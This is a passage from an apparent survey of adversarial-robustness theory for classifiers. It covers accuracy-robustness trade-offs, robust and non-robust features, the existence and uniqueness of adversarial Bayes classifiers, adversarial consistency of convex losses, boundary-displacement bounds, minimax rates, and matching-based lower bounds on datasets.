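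Suppose the adversary subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves x₁ alone. A class +1 input with x₁ = +1 now has weak features with mean −η. An unperturbed class −1 input with a misleading first feature has exactly the same distribution, so the classifier predicts +1 equally often on both. That prediction is correct for the attacked input and an error for the unperturbed one. The classifier's accuracy on attacked inputs with a correct first feature is therefore b, and by the same reasoning its accuracy on attacked inputs with a misleading first feature is a. Hence

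accuracy under this attack = p·b + (1 − p)·a.

The term in b is p/(1 − p) times as large as the corresponding term in the standard risk. The term in a is (1 − p)/p times as large, which is no more than p/(1 − p) because p is at least 1/2. So if the standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ,

adversarial accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy (δ = 1%) therefore has at most 19% adversarial accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only x₁ attains it. The bound holds for any classifier, regardless of its form or how it was trained, so a larger network or more data cannot raise it.

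### What the ideal classifiers and the SVM do with the weak features

The Bayes classifier adds up the evidence from all the features and predicts the sign of

x₁·ln(p/(1 − p)) + 2η(x₂ + … + x_{d+1}).

With these numbers, x₁ contributes 2.9 in either direction. The weak features contribute 18 on average in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 6, so they nearly always determine the prediction when they disagree with x₁. The standard risk is 0.05%. At ε = 0.06 the adversarial accuracy is 0.6%, even if the classifier uses only the sign of x₁ and so ignores small changes to it.

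The adversarial Bayes classifier at this radius predicts the sign of x₁ and gives the weak features no weight. Its adversarial risk is 5%. No classifier does better, because the adversary needs to shift each weak feature by only η to give it mean zero in both classes. The weak features then carry no information, and the best remaining prediction is right with probability p. The same argument makes the sign of x₁ optimal for every radius from η up to 1. At smaller radii the weak features keep a mean of η − ε, and the best rule still uses them but gives them less weight. At ε = η/2 the lowest possible adversarial risk is 2.1%.

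A linear SVM behaves like the Bayes classifier here. Tsipras and colleagues analyse a soft-margin SVM with unlimited data, a weight vector of length one, η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975. The SVM gives all weak features the same weight, because replacing two unequal weights with their average would shorten the weight vector without raising the hinge loss. One can therefore replace the weak features by their sum divided by √d, which has mean 4y and variance 1 when η = 4/√d. If this sum had a weight below 1/√2, the inputs with a misleading first feature would produce more hinge loss than a classifier that ignores x₁ has in total. The sum therefore gets at least as much weight as x₁ and almost always decides the prediction. The SVM has standard accuracy above 99% and adversarial accuracy below 1% at ε = 2η.

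A large margin offers no protection because the SVM's margin is Euclidean, while the adversary's limit is in ℓ∞ distance. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a typical input lies about 4 units from the boundary, but a perturbation of 0.08 in every coordinate has a Euclidean length of 8. An SVM trained to minimise the adversarial hinge loss at this radius drops the weak features and keeps an accuracy of p under attack.

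An attacked input usually looks more like a natural input from the other class, so these perturbations would not count as adversarial under the revised definition of Suggala and colleagues with the Bayes classifier as the reference. The bound matters only if the original label is still correct, as it is when a person sees no change in a picture.

### A trade-off without weak features

In the alternating-strips example of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, the Bayes classifier has 0% standard risk and 100% adversarial risk, while a constant prediction has 50% for both. The example has only one feature, which completely determines the label. Accuracy and robustness conflict because the strips are as wide as the perturbation radius.

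Pairing inputs, as in the two-interval example, shows why no classifier beats 50%. Each class-0 input has a class-1 partner one strip width to its right, and the adversary can move both to the same point by shifting each only half a strip width.

The trade-off disappears once the strips are more than four radii wide. Apart from effects at the two ends of the interval, the Bayes classifier then also has the lowest adversarial risk. With strips ten radii wide, only the 20% of inputs nearest to a boundary are vulnerable to attack, and pairing inputs across each boundary shows that no classifier can protect more.

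### Is the classifier too simple?

Trained networks show a similar loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues measured 92.2% standard accuracy after standard training and 86.5% after adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% to 57.8%. At 8/255, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy to 79.6%. On MNIST with a radius of 0.1, there was no loss. With few training images, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, and the loss appeared only as the training set grew. This is evidence against a shortage of data as the cause, but it doesn't show whether the images or the networks cause the loss.

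Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, argues that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness may arise because researchers search only among classifiers that are too simple. He assumes that accurate and robust image classifiers exist, because people seem to be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had questioned this assumption because people are less accurate than trained models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

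His first construction has n features, each equal to y with probability 0.51 and to −y with probability 0.49. The simple classifiers are the linear ones, and the adversary may change each feature by up to 1/2. With n = 40,000, the sum of the features averages 800 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign matches the label with probability Φ(4) = 99.997%. Random noise of up to 1/2 in each feature hardly matters because it mostly cancels. But an adversary can shift every feature by 1/2 in the same direction, which changes the sum by 20,000.

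Using fewer features makes a linear classifier less exposed and also less accurate. Nakkiran quantifies this for linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1:

adversarial risk + (standard risk)^γ ≥ 1.

The proof compares two bounds for a classifier that uses k features. All k features point to the wrong label at once with probability 0.49ᵏ, so the standard risk is at least that large. The accuracy under attack is at most exp(−k(ε − 0.02)²/2), because the classifier withstands the attack only if the features exceed their average by a wide margin. Both bounds shrink exponentially in k, and γ is the ratio of the two rates, (ε − 0.02)²/(2 ln(1/0.49)). (Nakkiran writes 0.01 in place of 0.02, but the average of y times a feature is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02.) For ε = 1/2, γ is about 0.16, so a standard risk of 1% implies an adversarial risk of at least 52%. The inequality covers only weights of 0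 and 1, but a separate theorem shows that no linear classifier has an adversarial risk close to zero.

A slightly more complex classifier avoids the trade-off. It rounds each feature to the nearer of −1 and 1 before adding them up, which undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. Its adversarial risk therefore equals its standard risk, 0.003% in the example.

Rounding is a simple repair, but Nakkiran's second construction shows that a robust classifier can be much more complex than an accurate one. The input contains a random string z of n bits and one extra coordinate equal to ε·g(z), where g is a function that no algorithm running in less than exponential time can predict noticeably better than chance. The label is g(z). A classifier that uses the extra coordinate is always right, but an adversary with radius ε can erase that coordinate. A robust classifier has to recover the bits of z, which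 is easy when ε is small, and then compute g, which takes exponential time. Nakkiran concedes that such a hard function is unlikely to occur in nature and suggests replacing it with one that is hard only for the classifiers in use, such as neural networks of a certain size.

### Which trade-offs remain when every classifier is allowed

The four examples differ in how low the adversarial risk can go without any restriction on the classifier:

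| Example | Standard risk of a Bayes classifier | Its adversarial risk | Lowest adversarial risk of any classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong and 10,000 weak features, ε = 0.06 | 0.05% | 99.4% | 5% |
| Alternating strips as wide as the radius | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Nakkiran's 40,000 features, ε = 1/2 | 0.003% | almost 100% (sum) or 0.003% (rounded sum) | 0.003% |
| Nakkiran's hard function | 0% | 100% (extra coordinate) or 0% (computing g) | 0% |

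In both of Nakkiran's examples, the fragile and the robust classifier agree on every input that can occur without an attack, so both are Bayes-optimal. Restricting the choice to simple classifiers rules out the robust one, so the fragility comes from that restriction rather than from Bayes optimality.

In the first two examples, the adversary can make inputs from different classes indistinguishable. Shifted Gaussian features look like natural features from the other class, and neighbouring strips meet at their common boundary. No amount of computation can recover the original label from such an input. In Nakkiran's first construction, a perturbed feature of 0.5 can only have started at 1, so a classifier can still recover the original features. This would be impossible at a radius of 1, because the adversary could set every feature to zero.

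The proof above also covers nonlinear classifiers, although *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers. The 2026 paper proves that, with unrestricted classifiers, the robust boundary stays close to the Bayes boundary at small radii. The two results are compatible because how small the radius must be depends on the distribution. In the example with weak features, it has to be well below η before the robust rule approaches the Bayes rule.

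The trade-offs from unequal class sizes and unequal noise in the Gaussian case also hold for every classifier. Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that another conflict arises when the distribution is unknown. Over a certain range of radii, a method that learns at the best possible rate for standard risk, uniformly over a class of distributions, cannot also learn at the best possible rate for adversarial risk.

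### Robust and non-robust features in images

For images, nobody can write down the distribution and check which case applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looked for evidence that real data contain something like the weak features. The paper defines a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive after the adversary makes each y·f(x) as small as possible. In the example with ε = 0.06, the average for x₁ falls from 0.90 to 0.84, so x₁ is robustly useful. For a weak feature, it falls from 0.03 to −0.03, so the feature is useful but non-robust.

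Their first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as the original. The new image kept the original's label. They then trained a fresh network on these images without any adversary and tested it on ordinary ones, attacking with an ℓ2 radius of 0.25:

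| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Standard, images matched to a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Standard, images matched to a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% |

Changing only the data thus made standard training considerably more robust, although still far less so than adversarial training.

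The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough for classification. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the training set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images when the target classes were random, compared with 10% for guessing. When each class had a fixed target, so that the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong label, accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that predict the classes of natural images. This also helps explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since both are likely to have learned the same patterns.

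Later work has disputed how much non-robust features explain. In a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network cannot learn to classify. Ilyas and colleagues cite this reply, accept that such examples exist, and claim only that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that do not use these features "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition, the overlapping representation of many features in one network, as a rival explanation.

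Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised classification. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with four methods, three of which use no labels, and then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned. They reported its accuracy as a fraction of the accuracy reached after training on ordinary images. In the worst of the four cases, the fraction was 0.79 for the robust images and 0.31 for the non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This result weakens the claim that non-robust features are natural properties of objects, but a Bayes classifier would use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not other training methods can use it.

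Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the supposedly robust images showed little robustness under AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks. This counts against the first experiment more than their other finding does. The comparison is not exact, because they used ℓ∞ attacks and Ilyas and colleagues used ℓ2 attacks. Under the ℓ2 attacks, accuracy stopped falling at about 48% however long the attack ran.

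*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the evidence for useful non-robust features beyond everyday photographs. *Natural Jammers* (2026), however, identifies unaltered test images on which robust models outperform standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors to non-robust features.

Even if networks rely on such features, an accurate classifier may not need to. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution on which standard training learns an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. We cannot tell from their image experiments whether CIFAR-10 resembles that distribution or the one with a single reliable feature.

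## Smooth overlapping classes: how far the robust boundary moves

Researchers designed most of the distributions in the last section to make accuracy and robustness conflict. The conflict is usually milder when the two classes have smooth densities that overlap. If the radius is also small, the adversarial Bayes classifier looks like the Bayes classifier with a slightly shifted boundary, and we can calculate or at least bound the shift.

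### The condition for a single threshold

Let p₀(x) and p₁(x) be the densities of the two classes on the number line, each multiplied by the share of inputs that the class supplies. Suppose a classifier predicts 1 above a threshold a. As in the two-interval example, moving the threshold right by a small step d protects some class-0 inputs, here with probability p₀(a − ε)·d, and exposes some class-1 inputs, with probability p₁(a + ε)·d. At the best threshold these must balance:

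p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε).

When ε = 0, this is the usual condition that the two densities are equal at the Bayes boundary. A solution can also be a maximum of the risk, so Frank adds a second-order test. At a minimum of the risk, the slope of p₁ at a + ε must be at least the slope of p₀ at a − ε. For a threshold b with class 1 on its left, the first-order condition becomes p₀(b + ε) = p₁(b − ε).

For two equally common Gaussian classes with variance 1 and means −m and m, the midpoint a = 0 solves the equation at every radius, but it passes the second-order test only up to ε = m, half the distance between the means. At ε = m, every threshold has an adversarial risk of exactly 50%. At larger radii, the midpoint is the worst threshold. With m = 1 and ε = 1.5, its adversarial risk is 69%, and the risk falls towards 50% as the threshold moves away in either direction, so a constant prediction does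 better at these radii, as noted earlier.

A boundary can also vanish while it still lies well inside the data. In another of Frank's examples, the inputs lie between −1 and 1, with p₀(x) = (1 + x)/6 and p₁(x) = (1 − x)/3. Two thirds of the inputs belong to class 1, and most of those are on the left. The condition puts the boundary at (1 + ε)/3, which gives an adversarial risk of 2(1 + ε)²/9. Always predicting class 1 has a risk of 1/3, so it is better once ε exceeds about 0.22. The boundary moves from 0.33 to 0.41 as ε grows from 0 to that value.

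In both examples the boundary moves by less than the radius. It can also move by much more. Suppose the two classes are equally common Gaussians with mean 0, and class 0 has a standard deviation of 2 and class 1 of 1. The Bayes classifier predicts class 1 between −1.36 and 1.36. The adversarial Bayes classifier predicts class 1 on a wider interval, from −b to b:

| Radius ε | Boundary b | Standard risk of the robust rule | Adversarial risk of the robust rule | Adversarial risk of the Bayes rule |
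|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 33.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 34.1% | 36.9% | 37.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 38.9% | 45.5% | 51.9% |
| 1.0 | 3.57 | 46.3% | 49.4% | 74.1% |

Widening the interval slightly protects class-1 inputs at b − ε and exposes class-0 inputs at b + ε. The interval widens because the class-1 inputs are denser. For small radii, b grows by about 1.7ε. If class 0 had a standard deviation of 1.1, the two densities would cross at a shallower angle and b would grow by about 10.5ε.

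When there are several boundary points, the same condition applies to each. Frank proves that if one-dimensional data have a density, there is always an adversarial Bayes classifier whose regions are all intervals longer than 2ε. One can find it by solving the condition for every candidate endpoint, forming the admissible combinations and comparing their risks.

### Why existence needs a proof

Comparing candidates finds the best classifier only if one exists. Adversarial risk could have a lower bound that classifiers approach but never reach, as 1/x² approaches zero. For standard risk, a best classifier exists because the Bayes rule gives one explicitly, but adversarial risk has no comparable formula.

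Even the risk may be undefined, because only measurable sets have a probability. The usual choice of measurable sets is the Borel sets, those built from open sets by countable unions, intersections and complements. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, point out that the enlarged region A^ε need not be Borel even when A is. They add that neglecting this problem has led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical work.

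One repair is to count every input whose distance from A is at most ε. These inputs always form a closed set, but they can include some that the adversary cannot move into A. For example, if A is the open interval (0, 1), the input −ε is at distance ε from A, but every point of A is more than ε away from it.

Another repair is to limit the adversary to moves strictly shorter than ε. The permitted moves then form an open ball, so the enlarged region is always open. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) use this approach in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* and prove that a minimiser exists both for data with a density and for a finite sample.

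Awasthi and colleagues keep the closed ball and enlarge the collection of admissible sets instead. They use the universally measurable sets, which have a well-defined probability under every distribution once all subsets of probability-zero sets are assigned probability zero. If A belongs to this collection, so does A^ε. They prove that a minimiser exists for perturbations in any norm if at least one class has a density. The 2021 version of their paper lacked this condition and covered fewer norms. The extended version corrects two errors in the 2021 theorems.

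The proof starts from a sequence of regions whose adversarial risks approach the lowest possible value. The next step is to pick a subsequence whose enlarged regions converge, and to show that the limiting region has a risk no higher than that value. Convergence is the difficult part, because arbitrary regions can become ever more ragged. Enlarging them prevents this, since each enlarged region is a union of balls of radius ε.

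The proof also shows that there is always an adversarial Bayes classifier for which every point labelled 1 lies in a ball of radius ε labelled entirely 1, and another with the same property for the other class. This is the higher-dimensional counterpart of Frank's minimum interval length.

When the data have a density, the choice between open and closed balls does not affect the risk of any region, because the points at distance exactly ε from a set have zero volume. The choice can matter for a finite sample, where a point may lie exactly ε from the boundary.

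Pydi and Jog also treat classification as a game between the classifier and the adversary, and prove that the game has an equilibrium in Euclidean space. The adversary can choose in advance how to move each class so that the lowest standard risk on the moved data equals the lowest adversarial risk on the original data. The closer pair of Gaussians in the earlier proof is one such choice. The general result belongs to the theory of optimal transport.

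### Frank's notion of uniqueness

The Bayes classifier is unique if any two Bayes classifiers differ only on a set of probability zero. This definition fails for adversarial risk, because relabeling a set of probability zero can expose nearby inputs to attack. Frank therefore calls two adversarial Bayes classifiers A₁ and A₂ equivalent up to degeneracy if every region that contains their intersection and lies within their union is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. Relabeling any of the points where they disagree then leaves the adversarial risk unchanged. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

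For example, suppose class 0 has density 1/5 between −1/4 and 1/4, and class 1 has density 3/5 on the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. At ε = 0.15, always predicting class 1 is optimal, with an adversarial risk of 10%. Predicting class 0 only between −0.1 and 0.1 has the same risk, because the adversary can push every class-0 input out of this interval and cannot push any class-1 input into it. Predicting class 0 on any subset of this interval also gives the same risk, so the two classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy.

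Their standard risks still differ. The constant prediction is wrong on all class-0 inputs, or 10% of the total, while the other classifier gets the middle ones right and has a standard risk of 6%. One can therefore recover some accuracy at no cost in robustness by choosing carefully among the optimal classifiers. (Frank puts the possible gain near 20 percentage points at ε = 1/8, but class 0 supplies only 10% of the inputs, and the gain there is 5 points.)

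Uniqueness can fail even when the Bayes classifier is unique. Let the inputs be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the probability of class 1 be 1/4 to the left of zero and 3/4 to the right. The only Bayes threshold is 0, with a standard risk of 25%. Each class has a density of 3/8 on the side where it is more common and 1/8 on the other. For any threshold a between −ε and ε, the point a + ε lies to the right of zero and a − ε to the left, so

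p₁(a + ε) = 3/8 = p₀(a − ε).

All these thresholds therefore have the same risk, 1/4 + 3ε/4. They are optimal up to ε = 1/3, where constant predictions become equally good.

At ε = 0.2, the thresholds −0.2 and 0.2 both have an adversarial risk of 40%, but they are not equivalent. If we start from the threshold 0.2 and also predict 1 at the single point 0, the adversary can also cause errors on class-0 inputs between −0.2 and 0 by moving them to 0, and the risk rises to 47.5%. The optimal classifiers again differ in standard risk, which is 25% for the threshold 0 and 30% for the thresholds −0.2 and 0.2.

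The tie depends on an exact symmetry. If the probability of class 1 to the right of zero were 0.8, the density of class 1 there would be 0.4, and −ε would be the only best threshold at small radii. In Frank's one-dimensional examples with classes of unequal size, the best classifier is often unique at all but a few radii. No general criterion for uniqueness is known, and the question is largely open in higher dimensions.

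### What this means for training with a convex loss

Adversarial training minimises a smoother substitute for adversarial risk, called an adversarial surrogate risk. Let f(x) be the classifier's score, y the label, −1 or +1, and φ a loss that falls as y·f(x) grows. For each input, the surrogate takes the largest value of φ that a permitted perturbation can cause. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) asks when this substitution is safe. A loss is adversarially consistent for a distribution if driving the surrogate risk to its minimum always drives the adversarial risk to its minimum.

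Most convex losses in common use are consistent for every distribution when there is no adversary. Meunier and colleagues proved that no convex loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution, but the known counterexample was a single unusual distribution. Frank later proved that, if the data have a density, a convex loss is adversarially consistent for the distribution exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The theorem applies to convex losses that are continuous, nonincreasing, and approach zero for large scores, including the hinge and logistic losses.

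The example with tied thresholds shows how training can fail. For any point z between −ε and ε, the adversary can move class-0 inputs from z − ε and class-1 inputs from z + ε to z, and the two groups are equally dense. The average loss at z is then proportional to φ(f(z)) + φ(−f(z)). For a convex loss, this sum is lowest when the score f(z) is zero, but very small positive or negative scores are almost as good.

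Now let the scores on this interval alternate rapidly between 1/n and −1/n. As n grows, the surrogate risk approaches its minimum. But the predictions also alternate, so the adversary can cause an error on every input it can move into the interval. At ε = 0.2 the adversarial risk is 55%, although 40% is possible.

For the two Gaussians with equal variances, a convex loss is adversarially consistent as long as ε is less than half the distance between the means. For the two with equal means and different variances, it is adversarially consistent at every ε. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, every loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense is also adversarially consistent, whether or not the data distribution has a density.

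The losses that are adversarially consistent for all distributions are those whose average at some pair of opposite scores, t and −t, is lower than their value at zero, so none of them are convex. All these results allow f to be any function and assume unlimited data, so they don't show that a particular network trained on a finite sample finds the optimum.

### Adversarial risk as a penalty on the boundary's length

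In two or more dimensions a boundary has a shape as well as a position. Bungert and colleagues describe the effect of an attack on the shape by rewriting the earlier decomposition as

adversarial risk = standard risk + ε × perimeter.

The perimeter here is the boundary risk divided by ε. The inputs that count towards boundary risk lie in a strip along the boundary, and the strip's width is proportional to ε. Dividing the strip's probability by ε gives roughly the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data along it. Bungert and colleagues call this perimeter nonlocal because it depends on the whole strip.

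Adversarial risk is therefore standard risk plus a penalty on long boundaries, and the radius sets the strength of the penalty. The identity is exact at every radius and for any distance metric. Similar penalties are common in image analysis, where they remove noise while keeping an image's main outlines.

The perimeter is submodular, meaning that for any two regions, the perimeters of their union and intersection add up to no more than the sum of the two regions' perimeters. The union and intersection of two adversarial Bayes classifiers are therefore also adversarial Bayes classifiers.

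Submodularity also leads to a convex problem with the same minimum. This relaxation replaces the region with a function that takes values between 0 and 1, and the perimeter with a convex penalty on the function's variation. The points where the solution exceeds a given level form an optimal region. For high-dimensional data, the convex problem is still very large.

At very small radii, standard risk dominates, and the penalty matters only between classifiers whose standard risk is equal. If the two classes are equally likely at every point in a region, a Bayes classifier can have a boundary of any length there. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that, under suitable conditions, the adversarial Bayes classifiers converge to a Bayes classifier with the smallest perimeter as ε tends to zero.

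### A bound on the displacement

If there is only one Bayes classifier, the adversarial Bayes classifiers converge to it, and the remaining question is how fast. Morris and colleagues measure the displacement by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a point that one classifier labels 1 to the nearest point that the other labels 1. They have to restrict the comparison to a bounded region because two hyperplanes at a slight angle, such as the Bayes and robust boundaries under an ℓ∞ attack, move apart without limit.

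They make three assumptions about the densities. The densities are continuous, and near the Bayes boundary they change at a bounded rate. The total density is positive everywhere. And close to the boundary, the difference between the two class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from it, so the classes do not stay nearly tied over a wide band. Under these assumptions, the displacement is at most

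- a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, which allows corners but no infinitely sharp spikes;
- a constant times ε if the boundary is smoother, so that its direction changes at a bounded rate from point to point.

The bounds hold for an adversary in any norm, as long as smoothness is defined to match that norm. Under ℓ∞ attacks, for example, some polygons count as smooth.

The square root comes from the perimeter penalty. If the region labelled 1 has a right-angled corner, rounding it off at a scale r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which lowers the adversarial risk by about εr. Rounding also mislabels an area of about r², where the densities differ by about r, so the standard risk rises by about r³. Rounding is worthwhile as long as r³ is smaller than εr, which holds up to r ≈ √ε. Morris and colleagues present this calculation as a heuristic argument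 that the rate cannot be improved.

On a smooth boundary, the displacement comes from curvature. Suppose the region labelled 1 is a disc of radius R. The strip of width ε just outside the circle has a slightly larger area than the strip just inside it, so more class-0 inputs are exposed than class-1 inputs. The robust boundary is therefore a slightly smaller circle. If the densities near the original circle are proportional to 1 + ks for class 0 and 1 − ks for class 1, where s is the distance outwards from the circle, the radius shrinks by about ε/(kR). The shift is larger when the boundary bends more sharply (small R) or the classes are harder to tell apart near it (small k).

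Morris and colleagues first sketch a proof for the case where the robust boundary is itself smooth. They take the point on it that lies farthest outside the Bayes region, at distance D. The robust boundary cannot bend strongly inwards there, so the balance condition implies that the ratio of class-1 to class-0 density is at least 1 − Cε for some constant C. The densities separate in proportion to distance, so the ratio is also at most 1 − cD for another constant c. Therefore D is at most (C/c)ε.

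Nobody knows in general whether the robust boundary is smooth, so the full proof uses a different argument. It shows that if the robust region extended too far beyond the Bayes region, cutting a ball out of it would lower the adversarial risk.

The previous bound, by Morris and Murray, was of order ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. Ignoring constants, this bound is 0.68 when ε = 0.01 and d = 10, while √ε is 0.1. The new exponents do not depend on the dimension, although the constants still grow with it.

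These constants matter because, in the example with equal means, b moved by 1.7ε or 10.5ε depending on how sharply the densities crossed. Frank gives conditions under which, in one dimension, the robust boundary stays within ε of the Bayes boundary, for instance when the inputs are uniform on an interval and the class probabilities vary continuously and are equal at only finitely many points. If the Bayes and robust classifiers also have the same number M of intervals, the robust classifier's standard risk is at most 4εMK higher than the Bayes classifier's, where K is the highest value of either density.

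Morris and colleagues prove that the same two rates hold with high probability for a classifier that minimises the adversarial risk on a finite sample, provided the data come from a bounded region where both classes have a density above some positive minimum. The proof requires the number of samples to grow roughly like ε^(−3d/2) for the √ε bound and slightly faster than ε^(−2d) for the ε bound. At ε = 0.1, again ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 32,000 and one million samples in three dimensions, and 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ in ten. Morris and colleagues expect about ε^(−d) samples to be enough, but even that is impractical for a small image, which has thousands of dimensions.

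### The cost in risk

Many inputs can be vulnerable to attack even when the boundary hardly moves. For two equal Gaussians the boundary doesn't move at all, yet the attack in the earlier example nearly tripled the risk. Zhang, Peng and Yang therefore study the adversarial risk itself and ask how far it must exceed the ordinary Bayes risk.

They start from the two-sided bound described earlier, which compares this excess with the sum of the excess standard risk and the probability that an attack can change the prediction. The proof considers one input x at a time. Let Δ be the distance between 1/2 and the probability of class 1 at x. If the adversary cannot change the prediction, the excess at x is the same as without an attack: 2Δ when the classifier disagrees with the Bayes rule and zero otherwise. If the adversary can change it, the adversary can always cause an error, while the Bayes rule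 errs with probability 1/2 − Δ. The excess is then 1/2 + Δ, which lies between 1/2 and 1. Averaging over inputs gives the bound.

The second part of this sum depends only on the position of the boundary and the density of the inputs, so Zhang, Peng and Yang can bound it geometrically. Their inputs lie in a unit cube, with a density between two positive constants, and the adversary uses the ℓ2 norm. The smoothness β measures how gradually the probability of class 1 varies. With β = 1 it changes at most in proportion to distance, and with β = 1/2 it may change as fast as the square root of distance. The margin exponent α measures how rare ambiguous inputs are, since the probability that Δ is below t is at most a constant times t^α.

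They determine the minimax rate for distributions of this kind. With n samples and αβ < 1, it is of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

For β = 1 and α = 0.5, the exponent of ε is 1.5/2 = 0.75, so reducing ε tenfold reduces the second term only by a factor of about 5.6. In the worst case, this term remains even if the distribution is known, so more data cannot remove it.

The exponent comes from a tradeoff between standard risk and exposure to attack. Suppose the probability of class 1 rises above 1/2 and falls below it again within a stretch of width h. With β = 1, it can differ from 1/2 by about h in that stretch. Ignoring the crossing adds about h² to a classifier's standard risk. Following it puts a boundary there, which exposes inputs with a total probability of about ε. Ignoring the crossing therefore gives lower robust risk when h is below about √ε, the same scale at which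 rounding off a corner lowers that risk.

A distribution with α = 0.5 can have about h^(−0.5) such crossings without having too many ambiguous inputs. At ε = 0.0001, the critical width is 0.01, so there is room for about ten crossings. Each adds a loss of about 0.0001, for a total of 0.001, or ε^0.75.

If αβ > 1, the increase in risk is of order ε, because the margin condition rules out that many crossings. If αβ = 1, the increase is also of order ε, with an extra logarithmic factor when β > 1. The assumptions of Morris and colleagues correspond to α = β = 1 on a bounded region, so the increase in risk is again of order ε, even where a corner moves by √ε.

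The probability of class 1 may also be smoother in some directions than in others. The first term of the rate depends on an average of the smoothness over all directions, but the second depends only on the least smooth direction. Extra smoothness in other directions therefore helps a learner estimate the boundary but does not change the order of the attack's effect.

Which term dominates depends on the radius. For β = 1 and αβ < 1, the two terms are equal at ε ≈ n^(−2/(2+d)), which is about 0.1 for a million samples in ten dimensions, ignoring constants. At smaller radii, the term due to limited data is larger than the term due to the attack.

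Zhang, Peng and Yang attain the rate by fitting polynomials in small cells, which they make larger than would be best for standard risk. The larger cells smooth away narrow crossings. The conflict noted earlier between the best rates for standard and adversarial risk can be modest. In one dimension with β = 1, α = 0.5 and ε = n^(−1/2), the best adversarial excess is of order n^(−3/8), while a method that also keeps the optimal rate for standard risk can reach only n^(−1/3). For a million samples, these differ by a factor of about 1.8.

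They also built a version that chooses the cell sizes by measuring adversarial risk on held-out data, and tested it on 569 breast-tumour cases, each described by three measurements. Averaged over 17 attack radii, its test error was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for an adversarially trained network, 7.0% for TRADES, and 8.9% and 9.6% for two nearest-neighbour methods.

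## Image datasets: how low the adversarial risk could be

The formulas in the last three sections require a known distribution, but for images researchers have only a finite set of labelled examples. For two classes, they can compute the lowest adversarial risk on such a set exactly, and for standard image datasets under ℓ∞ attacks it is almost always zero. It is harder to determine whether this result also holds for images outside the set.

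### Matching points from opposite classes

In a small example, four equally weighted points lie on the number line, with class 0 at 0 and 1 and class 1 at 1.5 and 4. Two points from opposite classes conflict if they are at most 2ε apart, because the adversary can then move both to their midpoint, as in the pairing argument for the two-interval example. A line joins each conflicting pair, and a matching is a set of these lines in which no point appears twice. Under attack, every classifier gets at least one point wrong on each line in a matching, and no two lines share a point, so the number of lines in the largest matching is a lower bound on the number of errors.

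At ε = 0.5, only the points 1 and 1.5 conflict, so the bound is one error in four, or 25%. At ε = 1, the point 1.5 also conflicts with 0. The two lines share the point 1.5, so the largest matching still has one line and the bound stays at 25%. At ε = 1.5, the points 1 and 4 conflict as well. Matching 0 with 1.5 and 1 with 4 gives a bound of 50%, which always predicting the same class achieves.

Some classifier always attains the bound. Because every line joins points of opposite classes, König's theorem implies that the largest matching has as many lines as the smallest set of points that touches every line. If we remove the points in that set, any two remaining points of opposite classes are more than 2ε apart, so the balls of radius ε around them do not overlap. We can then label each ball with the class of its centre, and only the removed points can produce errors. In the example at ε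 = 1, we remove the point 1.5, and a threshold at 2.5 protects the other three. The argument works in any number of dimensions and for any norm.

### From points to distributions

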